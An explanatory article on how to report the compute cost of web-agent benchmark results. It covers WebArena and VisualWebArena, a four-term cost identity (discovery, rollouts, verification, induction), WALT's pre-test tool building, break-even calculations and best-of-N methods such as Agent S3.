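# Reporting the Cost of Web-Agent Benchmark Results

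## How web agents are scored and where their compute goes

A web agent is a language model with surrounding software that reads web pages and acts on them to complete a task, such as ordering a product, looking up an old invoice or changing an account setting. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for each one. The main result is usually the success rate, the share of tasks that the check marks as completed. The success rate does not measure how much computing the agent used. One agent can use many times as much as another with a similar success rate, and papers often report only part of the total.

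WebArena-Pro is a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 web applications. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) report that two coding agents they had equipped with browser controls, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol, tied for first place at 62.3%. Model fees for the 300 tasks, including retries but not website hosting, were $386 for Claude Code and $166 for Codex. A simpler agent running Claude Opus 4.7 cost more, about $800, but completed only 25.3% of the tasks. Every agent had the same limit of 50 browser actions per task, but Kerboua and colleagues warn that a shared step limit does not equalize computing, since agents differ in how many tokens they use and how often they look at the page.

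### One shopping task, step by step

One task in the VisualWebArena benchmark is "Buy the least expensive red blanket from the 'Blankets & Throws' category." The run starts with a browser open on a shop's website. The agent receives an observation, which consists of the current page's address, the open tabs and the page's content. The content can be raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact text outline of the page originally meant for screen readers. Each button and link has a number.

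The software then builds a prompt from the task, the record of earlier actions and the new observation, and the model responds with one action. If the page contains an "Add to Cart" button with the number 1582, the action can be as short as "click [1582]". The browser carries out the action, and the loop repeats with an observation of the changed page. For the blanket, a sensible run would open the category, sort by price, look through the pictures for a red one, open its product page, add it to the cart, check out and stop.

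Every pass through the loop uses tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Screenshots are converted to tokens too. Providers usually charge by the token. Web pages are long and the agent needs a new one at almost every step, so token counts grow quickly. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) measured an agent that received the whole accessibility tree in a single prompt. The agent averaged 8,793 input tokens per model call and about 11 steps per task. It used 36.0 million tokens on 165 tasks, or roughly 218,000 per task.

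The scaffold is the software around the model. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory, stopping rules and any extra model calls, and it can matter more than the model. Hwang and colleagues ran GLM-4-32B in two scaffolds on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of the WebArena benchmark. The model completed 19.4% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold and 58.8% in their own. Part of that gain came from using more tokens. When they replaced the component that splits each page into sections and reads only the relevant ones, total tokens fell from 47.0 million to 36.0 million and the success rate fell to 41.2%.

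A rollout is one full attempt at a task, which for the blanket task runs from the starting page to the final order. Some scaffolds make several rollouts per task and keep the best. Some also call a model to check the agent's work before the agent stops. Verification cost is the compute used for this check.

After the agent stops, the benchmark's evaluator scores the result. The evaluator is a program or judge model separate from the agent. For the blanket task, it opens the shop's latest order and looks for a particular product code and the word "Red". If both are there, the task counts as a success. An agent that bought the second-cheapest red blanket scores zero, the same as one that never found the category. The evaluator's cost is separate from the agent's and often small. In WebArena-Pro, the judge model cost less than $4 per 300-task evaluation of the coding agents.

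### WebArena and VisualWebArena

Much of the published work on web agents uses two related benchmarks. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and also provides a map and an encyclopedia. Researchers host these sites on their own machines and can reset them to the same starting state, which live websites do not allow. Depending on the task, the agent must find information, reach a particular page or change the site. The evaluator compares written answers with a reference answer, either literally or using a language model. For the other tasks, it inspects the resulting page or database. The best agent in the original paper, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for humans.

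*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) added 910 tasks that require an agent to look at pictures. It keeps the shop and the forum and adds a site for classified advertisements. About a quarter of the tasks include an image in the instructions, and 46 tasks are deliberately impossible, which the agent has to recognize and explain. The best agent of early 2024 succeeded on 16.4% of the tasks, while seven college students succeeded on 88.7% of a sample of 230.

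Scores have since risen a long way. The highest WebArena score in a comparison that Hwang and colleagues compiled in June 2026 is 61.7%, from IBM's agent CUGA. The highest published VisualWebArena score as of December 2026 appears to be 58.3%, which *PANDO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reported in May. The *PANDO* agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, so a current model in a good scaffold may well score higher than the published results.

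A success rate also depends on the evaluator's accuracy. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the failed runs of a GPT-5.5 agent in four configurations. In each configuration, the reviewers found 9 to 14 tasks out of 165 that the agent had completed but the evaluator had rejected, often because a correct answer was in the wrong format. Counting these tasks as successes raises the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Because the review covered only failed runs, it could only raise scores, and the number of wrongly accepted runs remains unknown.

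Researchers have repaired problems in both WebArena and VisualWebArena. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports its results on WebArena-Verified, a later release with audited tasks, checked reference answers and deterministic evaluators. For VisualWebArena, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, fixed parsing bugs, wrong annotations and mismatches between tasks and their checks before scoring their own agent. Such repairs make scores more trustworthy but harder to compare with older ones. They also affect cost reports, because the cost per completed task is the total cost divided by the number of tasks the evaluator counts as completed.

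### Why a success rate needs a cost beside it

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed, and a majority vote over many answers is often more accurate than a single answer. Developers can therefore raise an agent's accuracy by running the model more often. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) bases an argument for cost control on this. It cites AlphaCode, a system that writes solutions to programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% without retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million, with no sign of a ceiling.

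If more attempts keep raising the score, a leaderboard that doesn't report costs rewards whoever spends the most. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that even researchers who only want to find the better design have to control for cost, because otherwise they can't tell whether a higher score came from a better idea or a larger budget.

They tested the point on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They reran three published agents that had claimed top results. LDB debugs code that fails its tests, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. Against these they set some deliberately simple baselines:

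- *Retry* calls the same model up to five times and stops as soon as the code passes the example tests that come with the problem.
- *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0 to 0.5 over the five attempts.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one whenever the code fails a test.

Each agent attempted all 164 problems five times. The recorded accuracy and total cost are averages over the five runs, with cost calculated at April 2024 prices.

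| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

Warming matched the best of the elaborate agents for well under half the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming but scored lower, and even fell slightly below a single call to GPT-4. Retrying costs only 30% more than one call, rather than five times as much, because the agent makes another attempt only on the minority of problems where the first attempt fails. The pattern was the same with older versions of the models, where LATS scored 83.5% for $360.02 and warming scored 90.6% for $3.88. None of the papers behind the three agents had made cost a headline figure or compared its agent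 with baselines like these.

The models in this experiment are long out of date, and the result should be applied to web tasks with caution. HumanEval problems come with example tests, so the agent can check whether an attempt has worked without paying for another model call. A shop's website has no comparable test for whether the agent has found the cheapest red blanket. To decide whether to try again, a web agent usually has to pay for a model to judge the first attempt, and the judgment may be wrong. Allowing more steps does not reliably help either. In the audit by Gan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with a memory scaffold completed 58 tasks under a limit of 15 steps and 57 under a limit of 25, by the human count. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that planning and reflection might be worth the cost on harder problems than HumanEval's. The experiment's method still applies to web agents, which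 is to report the cost next to the score and include a simple agent that spends the same amount of money.

### The cost identity

Putting a cost next to the score requires a rule for what to count. Li and colleagues proposed one in the paper on their agent PANDO. They split the average cost of a task into four terms:

average cost per task = discovery cost ÷ number of tasks + rollouts × execution cost + verification cost + induction cost

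In their notation:

$$\overline{C} = \frac{C_{\text{pre}}}{|\mathcal{B}|} + \overline{N_{\text{rollout}}\,C_{\text{exec}}} + \overline{C_{\text{verify}}} + \overline{C_{\text{induce}}}$$

- $\overline{C}$ is the average cost per task. A bar always means an average over the tasks of the benchmark.
- $C_{\text{pre}}$ is the discovery cost, all compute spent before the first scored task, for example on exploring a shop's website and writing a search tool for it.
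- $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of tasks in the benchmark $\mathcal{B}$, which is 910 for VisualWebArena. Dividing by it gives the amortized discovery cost, each task's share of a one-time expense.
- $N_{\text{rollout}}$ is the number of rollouts the agent makes on a task.
- $C_{\text{exec}}$ is the execution cost, the compute that goes into reading pages and choosing actions in one rollout.
- $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the verification cost, the compute for extra model calls that check the agent's work on a task.
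- $C_{\text{induce}}$ is the induction cost, the compute spent during the test on turning finished tasks into reusable skills, workflows or memories.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 shopping tasks. Before the test, an agent uses 3 million tokens to explore the shop, or 30,000 per task. It then attempts every task twice at 80,000 tokens per attempt, or 160,000 per task. Checking the two attempts takes 40,000 tokens per task, and writing down what it has learned takes another 10,000. The average total is 30,000 + 160,000 + 40,000 + 10,000 = 240,000 tokens per task, or 24 million for the whole benchmark.

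A paper that reported only the length of a typical attempt would give 80,000 tokens, a third of the true figure. A paper that left out only the exploration would give 210,000. Only exploration adds fewer tokens per task as the benchmark grows. With 1,000 tasks and the same total exploration, it would add 3,000 tokens per task, and the average would be 213,000.

The bar in the second term covers the product, so the term is calculated by multiplying rollouts by execution tokens per rollout for each task and then averaging. Multiplying the two averages instead gives too low a figure when agents retry more on long tasks, as they often do. Suppose one task takes a single rollout of 10,000 tokens and another takes three rollouts of 30,000 each. The true average is 50,000 tokens per task, but multiplying the average number of rollouts (2) by the average of the two tasks' tokens per rollout (20,000)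 gives only 40,000.

Li and colleagues say explicitly that the identity is bookkeeping, which holds by definition and does not show which use of compute is best. In the invented example, the developer would need success rates measured at different levels of compute to know whether the second attempt justified its 80,000 tokens, or whether exploration would have been a better use of them. The identity is useful because it makes omissions visible. According to Li and colleagues, published VisualWebArena results routinely leave out at least one of the four terms, most often discovery, and comparisons across papers are unreliable until someone recovers the missing term or marks it as unreported. A missing term is unknown, and treating it as zero favors the paper that disclosed less.

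### Four VisualWebArena systems in the identity

Li and colleagues used the identity to sort four earlier systems by where they use more compute than a bare agent, which runs a single rollout with no discovery, verification or induction. Tree Search and ExACT both explore several sequences of actions for each task. WALT (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds tools for each website before the test. SGV, by Andrade and colleagues, adds a model that checks the agent's work. The table's last column gives the token use that Andrade and colleagues report, as a multiple of their own base agent's.

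| System | Success rate | Where the extra compute goes | Tokens, relative to SGV's base agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree Search (2024) | 26.4% | Rollouts: a search over branches of possible actions | 4.9× |
| ExACT (2024) | 33.7% | Rollouts: a tree search with added reflection | 9.3× |
| WALT (2025) | 52.9% | Discovery: building website tools before the test | not reported |
| SGV (2025) | 54.0% | Verification: model calls that check the agent's work | 2.2× |

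PANDO, the later system, which scored 58.3%, makes one rollout per task. It uses its extra compute mainly for induction, with a light form of verification.

The scores come from different papers, so they are only roughly comparable. Andrade and colleagues list Tree Search at 29%, and Prabhu and colleagues list SGV at 50.2%, a figure presumably taken from an earlier version of the SGV paper. SGV also benefited from the repaired evaluators.

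Similar caution applies to the token multiples. Without any verifier, the base agent of Andrade and colleagues completed 45% of the tasks, more than ExACT did with 9.3 times the tokens. This does not prove that tree search is useless, because the base agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model than any available to the two search systems in 2024, and on a benchmark with fewer bugs. A fair test of search would run the same model with and without it.

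Assigning a real system's compute to the four terms takes some judgment. For example, tree search typically uses a model to score the agent's progress and identify promising branches. Those calls could count as verification or as part of the rollouts. The total is the same either way if each call is counted exactly once, but researchers should state which term includes them.

WALT also falls under two terms. Li and colleagues place it under discovery, but Prabhu and colleagues also gave their agent an external verifier during the test. On the classified-advertisements tasks, they found that adding that verifier to an agent without tools raised the success rate from 57.5% to 59.4% and the average number of steps from 8.9 to 11.0. A full account of WALT therefore needs figures for both discovery and verification.

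WALT and SGV score 1.1 percentage points apart, which is about 10 tasks out of 910. With scores this close, compute would be the natural way to choose between them, but the published figures do not allow that comparison. SGV's compute multiple is known, but Prabhu and colleagues give no figure for the compute WALT uses in discovery and mention it only as a limitation of their method.

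## Counting work done before the benchmark starts

WALT's figures leave out the compute used for preparation. Benchmark websites are available in advance and do not change, so a developer can have an agent explore a site before the test and write small programs for the functions it finds. The agent then starts the test with those programs ready and needs fewer steps per task. Its success rate and step count cover only the test, so the agent appears to use less compute than it does.

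### How WALT prepares

A classifieds site has functions for searching, choosing a category and sorting by price. An ordinary web agent operates them by clicking and typing, and works out how again on every task. Finding the cheapest blue kayak takes it eight or more actions. Prabhu and colleagues designed WALT to turn such functions into tools, which are small programs the agent can call. A single call can search for "blue kayak" in the Boats category and sort the results by price.

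WALT builds the tools for each website in four stages:

1. A browser agent with a logged-in account explores the site. It visits the main sections, opens menus and lists functions that a typical user would want, such as searching listings or posting a comment. Its instructions ask for at least 10 to 20 of them.
2. The agent demonstrates each function by carrying it out on the site, for example by trying all the filters and sorting options of a search page. The software records the actions and a stable identifier for each page element involved.
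3. A second agent generates a tool from the recording. Where it can, it replaces a chain of clicks with one web address that contains the search terms. Where a page is too unpredictable for a fixed script, it leaves the step to a language model. It also defines the inputs that the tool accepts and prepares some test inputs.
4. A fresh browser agent validates the tool by running it on the test inputs. If the tool fails, WALT uses the error messages to start again from the demonstration. It drops any tool that has not passed after a fixed number of attempts.

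All four stages use model calls, and those calls count toward discovery cost. This includes validation, because it checks a tool before the test rather than the agent's work on a task.

Most tools passed on the first attempt, but a few needed up to four, including one that searches the map and one that posts a comment on the code-hosting site. Each new attempt repeats the demonstration, generation and validation, so these tools may have cost about four times as much as the others.

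WALT produced more than 50 tools for the sites of WebArena and VisualWebArena. Nine of them were for the classifieds site, where the agent called the search tool 262 times in 234 tasks. With GPT-5-mini as the model and everything else unchanged, the tools raised the success rate on that site from 57.5% to 61.5% and cut the average number of steps from 8.9 to 6.5. Six of the nine tools contain no step that needs a language model. The agent can skip the reasoning during the test because WALT did it beforehand, when building the tools.

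### What the developers disclosed

The October 2025 paper by Prabhu and colleagues contains the prompts for exploring a site and generating tools, pseudocode for the loop, and the number of attempts each finished tool took. These attempt counts are its closest measure of the cost of discovery, but they cover only tools that eventually passed. Li and colleagues, who cite the 2026 ICLR version, still list that cost as unreported.

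It is also unclear which model was used for exploration. Prabhu and colleagues name GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini as the models of their base agent, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for a rival agent they tested. According to Li and colleagues, WALT used Claude Sonnet 4 for discovery. The same number of tokens can cost several times more on one model than on another, so a report of discovery costs needs to name the model.

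At the start of a task, WALT's agent searches a database of summaries of earlier runs and adds the one from the most similar task to its prompt. Prabhu and colleagues also do not state which runs produced these summaries. If the summaries came from the exploration stage, their cost belongs to discovery. If the agent wrote them during the test, it belongs to induction. They could also come from an earlier pass over the benchmark itself, which would be the most expensive source and would mean that the agent had help from earlier attempts at the test tasks. The database stores each summary under a task instruction, which suggests that the runs were complete tasks rather than demonstrations of single functions, but the paper does not confirm this.

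Li and colleagues recovered the main missing figure from logs that WALT's developers had released. Discovery used 14.2 million input tokens and 2.1 million output tokens. They estimate the one-time cost at about $43.7, which must include a discount for cached input. They report that running the agent on one VisualWebArena task costs $0.593, excluding discovery.

Their paper also gives a formula for discovery cost, but it treats a maximum as a minimum, an easy mistake to make when no logs are available. The formula puts the cost at at least about 100 × *K* × *κ*, where *K* is the number of tools and *κ* is the cost of one step. The 100 comes from WALT's public code, which allows up to 100 exploration steps per tool, but an agent that understands a search page after 12 steps uses only 12. For 50 tools, the formula implies at least 5,000 exploration steps, although 5,000 is the most the code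 allows.

Judging by the logs, the real number was probably well below the limit. At the 8,793 input tokens per call that Hwang and colleagues measured for their whole-page agent, 5,000 steps would use about 44 million input tokens, three times the total in the logs. The comparison is rough because the two agents read pages differently. A limit is still worth reporting when a developer has nothing better, provided the developer calls it an upper bound and notes that it does not include generating and validating the tools.

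### The effect of the number of tasks

The amortized discovery cost depends on how many tasks share the bill. Li and colleagues worked out WALT's cost per task for three sizes of test:

| Tasks in the test | Discovery cost per task | Total cost per task | Increase over $0.593 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | $0.048 | $0.641 | 8% |
| 100 | $0.437 | $1.03 | 74% |
| 30 | $1.457 | $2.05 | 246% |

Leaving out discovery makes WALT look about 8% cheaper than it was on the full benchmark, a difference that would rarely change a ranking. On a 30-task test, the true cost is about three and a half times the reported cost. Discovery costs as much as the test when the test has about 74 tasks.

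Many tests use far fewer than 910 tasks because a full run is expensive. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, and Li and colleagues used 300 of the VisualWebArena tasks to measure what each part of their agent contributed. Adding WALT's discovery cost would raise the cost per task 45% above the headline figure on a 165-task test and 25% above it on a 300-task test. A report that gives only an amortized cost per task therefore cannot be compared with another. It needs to give the one-time cost and the number of tasks separately so that readers can redo the division.

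The reader also has to know which websites the tool-building cost covers. WALT builds tools site by site, and VisualWebArena has three sites. For a sample of 30 tasks that includes all three, the total is $2.05 per task. If each site accounted for a third of the $43.7, the total for 30 shopping tasks would be $1.08 per task, because the agent would need only the shop's tools. Two benchmarks can also share a site, as WebArena and VisualWebArena share the shop and the forum. One set of tools can serve both, so charging the whole cost to each benchmark would count it twice.

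The $0.593 is also in some doubt. Li and colleagues attribute it to WALT's public release, but their cost table lists $0.592 next to a 45.2% success rate from their own rerun of WALT. The published success rate is 52.9%. A cost and a success rate should come from the same run, since the cost per success over 910 tasks, with discovery included, is $1.42 at the lower rate and $1.21 at the higher one.

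### When preparation pays for itself

The number of tasks in a benchmark matters little to someone who wants to use the agent. Kapoor and colleagues divide an agent's total cost into fixed costs, the one-time expenses of optimizing it, and variable costs, which depend on the tokens it uses each time it runs. WALT's $43.7 is a fixed cost and its $0.593 per task is a variable cost. The more often the agent runs, the larger the variable cost's share of the total. A company with a million tasks on the same three sites could ignore the discovery cost, but a person with five tasks should probably not build tools.

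The break-even point is the number of tasks after which the preparation has paid for itself:

$$N^{*} = \frac{C_{\text{pre}}}{c_{\text{without}} - c_{\text{with}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{pre}}$ is the one-time cost of preparation, and $c_{\text{without}}$ and $c_{\text{with}}$ are the costs of one task without and with it. The denominator is the saving per task. If that saving is zero or negative, the preparation never recovers its cost, although it may still be worthwhile if it raises the success rate.

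Only a rough estimate is possible for WALT, because neither Prabhu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report what the same agent costs without tools. If cost is proportional to the number of steps, the drop from 8.9 steps to 6.5 implies that the agent would cost about $0.81 per task without tools, and that the tools save $0.22 per task. The savings would then cover the cost of creating the tools after about 200 tasks, so a full VisualWebArena run would recover that cost but a 100-task test would not. The step counts come from one site and from a different model than the price, so the real number of tasks needed could easily be half or twice as large.

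Kapoor and colleagues measured a break-even point on a task outside the browser. They used HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, and DSPy, a framework that automatically selects worked examples to put in an agent's prompt. DSPy's default settings raise accuracy but make prompts long and expensive, so they searched for settings that kept the accuracy with fewer tokens. The search reduced the variable cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 questions. Their test had only 200 questions, so the optimized agent was more expensive over the test, although it would be much cheaper in regular use. A fair report of such an agent should include both the one-time cost of optimization and the variable cost, because either one alone would lead some readers to choose the wrong agent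 for the amount they plan to use it.

#### Learning a website's internal interface

On live websites, preparation can pay for itself much sooner. When a page loads, the browser usually fetches its data through internal addresses that the public never sees. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) tests Unbrowse, a system that finds these addresses by monitoring the browser's traffic and stores them in an index that many agents can share. An agent can then use a stored address to request the data without opening a browser. Tham works for the company that develops Unbrowse.

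The system took a median of 8.2 seconds the first time it used an unfamiliar website, in a sample of 20 sites, and a median of 0.64 seconds for later requests to the same sites. In a separate test on 94 sites, an ordinary browser script took a median of 3.4 seconds to get the same kind of data. The system is therefore 4.8 seconds slower than the script on the first use and about 2.8 seconds faster on each later use, so its total time is lower by the third use.

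Averages are the better basis for a total, because a few slow sites can account for much of the time. The average first use took 12.4 seconds. Across the 94 sites, stored requests averaged 0.95 seconds and the browser script 3.4 seconds. At those averages, the system has taken less total time than the browser script by the fifth use. Tham and colleagues give a break-even point of three to five uses for popular requests, which fits both calculations.

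These are times, so they do not show how many tokens an agent would save. The comparison also leaves out the preparation behind the browser script, which extracted exactly the right fields because someone had told it where on each page to look. A web agent that had to find the fields with a language model would be slower than the script, and Unbrowse would probably overtake it sooner. Unbrowse also found no usable address on 2 of the 20 sites. A developer who plans to prepare many sites has to spread the work spent on such failures over the sites where preparation succeeded.

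Preparation may also need repeating. Prabhu and colleagues expect WALT's tools to drift out of date after a major redesign of a website, while Unbrowse retests its stored addresses every six hours. A benchmark site never changes, so a tool built for it keeps working. On a real site, the discovery cost is spread over only the tasks that the agent completes before the next redesign. If that number is below the break-even point, the tools cost more than they save.

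#### Reusing a solution to the same task

The break-even point also depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. In *LongWoF-Bench* (2026), researchers at the company EvoMap measured the costs of both finding solutions and reusing them. The benchmark has automatically checked programming, mathematics and rule-following tasks, but no web tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 first attempted each task, with feedback from the checking program after a failure. EvoMap's software then condensed a successful attempt into a short record of what had worked. Finally, the model made a single new attempt at the same task with the record in its prompt.

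The researchers ran this comparison on the 252 tasks that the model had eventually solved. They also tested a single attempt with general written instructions for the task, and one with no help.

| Method | Model calls | Tasks solved | Total tokens | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery with feedback | 404 | 252 | 1,333,968 | 5,294 |
| One attempt with the record | 252 | 200 | 723,480 | 3,617 |
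| One attempt with written instructions | 252 | 161 | 803,099 | 4,988 |
| One attempt with no help | 252 | 138 | 651,388 | 4,720 |

Compared with repeating the whole discovery process each time, the records save tokens from the first reuse, though the model solves 52 fewer tasks. Compared with written instructions, they save about 80,000 tokens in each round of the 252 tasks, which offsets the tokens used for discovery after about 17 rounds. Compared with no help, they never offset those tokens in total, because they make the prompts longer and add about 72,000 tokens per round. But the model also solves more tasks with the records, so they save about 1,100 tokens per solved task and, by that measure, offset the discovery tokens after about six rounds. A developer who reports a break-even point should therefore state which alternative it is measured against and whether the saving is per task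 or per solved task.

All of these figures are too low, because *LongWoF-Bench* excludes the cost of condensing the attempts into records. The records were also used only on the tasks they came from. WALT's search tool can help with hundreds of different requests, while a record for one task may not help much with another.

### Boundary cases

Defining discovery cost as all compute used before the first scored task is simple but very broad. Taken literally, it would include every experiment a research group ran in the year before its paper. A workable rule is to count the compute needed to apply the published method to a new website, and to list any other preparation separately. This rule is hardest to apply in the four cases below.

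#### Hand-written rules

In mid-2024, STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with a success rate of 35.8%. Kapoor and colleagues found that its developers had written fixed procedures for particular kinds of WebArena task. For tasks that involve a forum user's profile, for example, STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. WALT's tools contain similar shortcuts, but WALT used model calls to find them. STeP has no such discovery cost because its developers wrote its shortcuts by hand.

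The case for counting hand-written rules is that human work replaces compute and can produce better results. Prabhu and colleagues tried a version of WALT in which they demonstrated the functions on the classifieds site themselves. With GPT-5-mini and otherwise identical settings, this version had a success rate of 66.0%, compared with 61.5% for the version with tools the agent discovered. A cost report that counted only tokens would make the version with human demonstrations look better and cheaper because it would omit the researchers' hours.

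However, there is no good way to convert hours of human work into tokens. Wages differ between countries, few researchers record their time, and a rule that takes a minute to write may rest on years of experience with websites. Adding an invented dollar amount would make the total less reliable. It is better to leave hand-written rules out of the total but list how many there are, which sites they cover and, if known, how long they took to write. The same applies to agents that learn during the test but start with some routines, such as PANDO, which starts with 12.

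Rules or tools that a developer buys are easier to account for because they have a price. Tham and colleagues estimate that installing a set of stored addresses from their index would cost $0.005 to $0.02, compared with $0.10 to $0.53 for an agent to find them again with a browser. The report should include this fee in the discovery cost. It should also name the supplier, since the fee may be well below the cost of the original discovery work.

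#### Tuning on the test sites

Developers commonly run an agent on a benchmark, read the failures, change the prompt and run it again. Each round can cost as much as the final test. At $0.593 per task, one pass over the 910 VisualWebArena tasks costs about $540, or 12 times what WALT spent on discovery. If reports leave tuning costs out of the total, a developer can avoid reporting discovery costs by doing the same work in trial runs.

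Tuning is worth listing separately because it can change what the score means. An agent adjusted to the test tasks may do worse on others, and adding $540 to its cost does not correct for that. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark for general web skills should keep some tasks hidden from developers, and that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more these should differ from the tasks used in development. WebArena has no such hidden set. Kapoor and colleagues classified eight benchmarks as testing a whole domain, such as web browsing, and only one of them had suitable hidden tasks or plans for them.

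By the rule above, tuning counts toward discovery cost if it would have to be repeated for each new website. Tuning that the developer did once for all websites belongs in a separate entry. In either case, the report should give the number of tuning runs and state whether they used tasks from the final test, because readers need both to interpret the success rate.

#### Failed development runs

Some failures are part of the method. WALT abandons tools that fail validation, and anyone who uses it on a new site has to expect the same. The discovery cost should include these failures, and leaving them out can change the total considerably. The 404 model calls in the EvoMap study cover only the 252 benchmark tasks that the model solved, and exclude the 526 it failed. No successful attempt took more than three rounds. If the failed attempts had the same limit, they used up to 1,578 more calls,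 and finding the 252 solutions could have taken almost five times as many calls as reported.

Other failures are part of the research. If a group tries ten designs and publishes the best, the cost per task should not include the other nine, because users of the published agent do not have to repeat those experiments. Including them would also put the first group to find a good design at a disadvantage, since a second group could copy it and report a much lower cost. The total compute for development is still useful as a separate figure, together with the number of designs that the researchers tried on the test tasks. The failed designs may have helped the group find the good one, and a group with a large budget can try more designs and is more likely to get a high score by luck.

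#### Training a model for particular sites

A developer can also prepare an agent by changing the model itself. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The agent attempts a pool of tasks and keeps the attempts that the evaluator marks as successful. GPT-4o turns groups of similar attempts into reusable skills, and the small model then trains on the successful attempts. After five rounds, the agent completes 42.7% of WebArena tasks, compared with 31.6% for the best rival method the researchers ran on the same model.

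He and colleagues report an average of 79,000 tokens per successful WebArena task, compared with 224,000 for a simple agent with neither skills nor training. The 79,000 figure excludes training and the roughly 500 GPT-4o calls per run that produce the skills. They estimate that GPT-4o accounted for about 70% of their total dollar cost.

The amount of training is also uncertain. He and colleagues write in one place that a full run on WebArena takes nearly 36 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, or about 288 processor-hours, but elsewhere they give the total as about 36 processor-hours. The first figure works out to 21 minutes of processor time for each of WebArena's 812 tasks, and the second to less than 3 minutes. A report should give the number of processors and the hours separately, so that readers can check the product. He and colleagues also tested 12 alternative settings for their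 method. If each required a full run, that development work took about 12 times as much compute as training the final agent.

There is a strong case for counting training that serves a particular set of websites, because it does the same job as WALT's exploration. The case against a single total is that processor-hours and tokens are different units, and that others can use the model without repeating the training once the developers release it. Training may also help on websites outside the training set. On another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, He and colleagues kept the sites of three subject areas out of training, and the agent still completed 43.5% of the tasks on those sites. They describe no such separation for WebArena, so the model may have trained on solutions to some of the tasks in the final test.

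The practical solution is to convert the training to dollars at a stated rental price, include that amount in the discovery cost, and list the processor-hours next to it. The original training of a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 can be left out, because it does not serve any particular website and providers presumably recover part of its cost through token prices.

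## Counting attempts, checking and learning during the test

Discovery ends when the first scored task begins. The other three terms of the cost identity (rollouts, verification and induction) build up while the agent works through the benchmark. A developer who logs every model call has the data for all three, but still must decide which calls belong to the agent and what to compare the total with.

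### Search, voting and repeated rollouts

An agent using tree search tries several actions within one task. From a given page, it proposes a few actions, carries them out and has a model rate the results. It continues from the most promising page and returns to an earlier one if that branch fails. In the red blanket task, one branch might use the search box and another the category menu. Only one branch ends in the final order, but the agent uses tokens on all of them. Li and colleagues estimate that cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of branches, so counting only the steps in the winning branch would leave out most of the cost.

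*AtomSearch* (Tong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search for a different purpose, to revise an agent's written instructions. It counts the edits that led to the chosen version separately from the total number of evaluations, including those of versions the search discarded. Developers of web agents that use tree search should also report both numbers.

Another method samples several candidate actions at each step and carries out the most common one. The agent still makes a single rollout, so the additional model calls don't show up in the number of attempts and must be included in the execution cost. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested this voting with up to 20 candidates per step. On WebArena-Lite, 10 candidates raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%. Going from 10 to 20 doubled the tokens and lowered the success rate by 0.2 points. On Online-Mind2Web, which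 uses live websites, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20. The likely reason is that candidates with the same meaning but different wording split the vote.

#### Agent S3 and best-of-N

In best-of-N, an agent makes N full rollouts of the same task and submits one of them. Agent S3, a 2025 agent that operates a desktop computer, makes ten rollouts per task. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a competing agent, Agent S3 first condenses each rollout into a short account of the actions and their effects, because complete recordings are too long to compare directly. A judge model then compares the accounts and picks one rollout.

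*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports results on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The test had 361 tasks, with a limit of 100 steps each.

| Model | Rollouts per task | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | none | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10 | Agent S3's own | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | Agent S3's own | 72.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1 | none | 49.8% |
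| GPT-5 Mini | 10 | WebJudge | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10 | Agent S3's own | 60.2% |

With GPT-5, running ten rollouts per task instead of one raised the success rate by 7.3 points, or about 26 tasks. One rollout takes about 35 model calls, so ten take about 350, plus the calls that condense and compare the rollouts. Li and colleagues put Agent S3's overhead at about ten times a single rollout, which is best read as a minimum because the ten rollouts alone account for it. The agent uses 1.6 rollouts per completed task when it tries each task once and 14.3 when it tries ten times. The 26 additional tasks took about 3,250 additional rollouts, or roughly 125 each.

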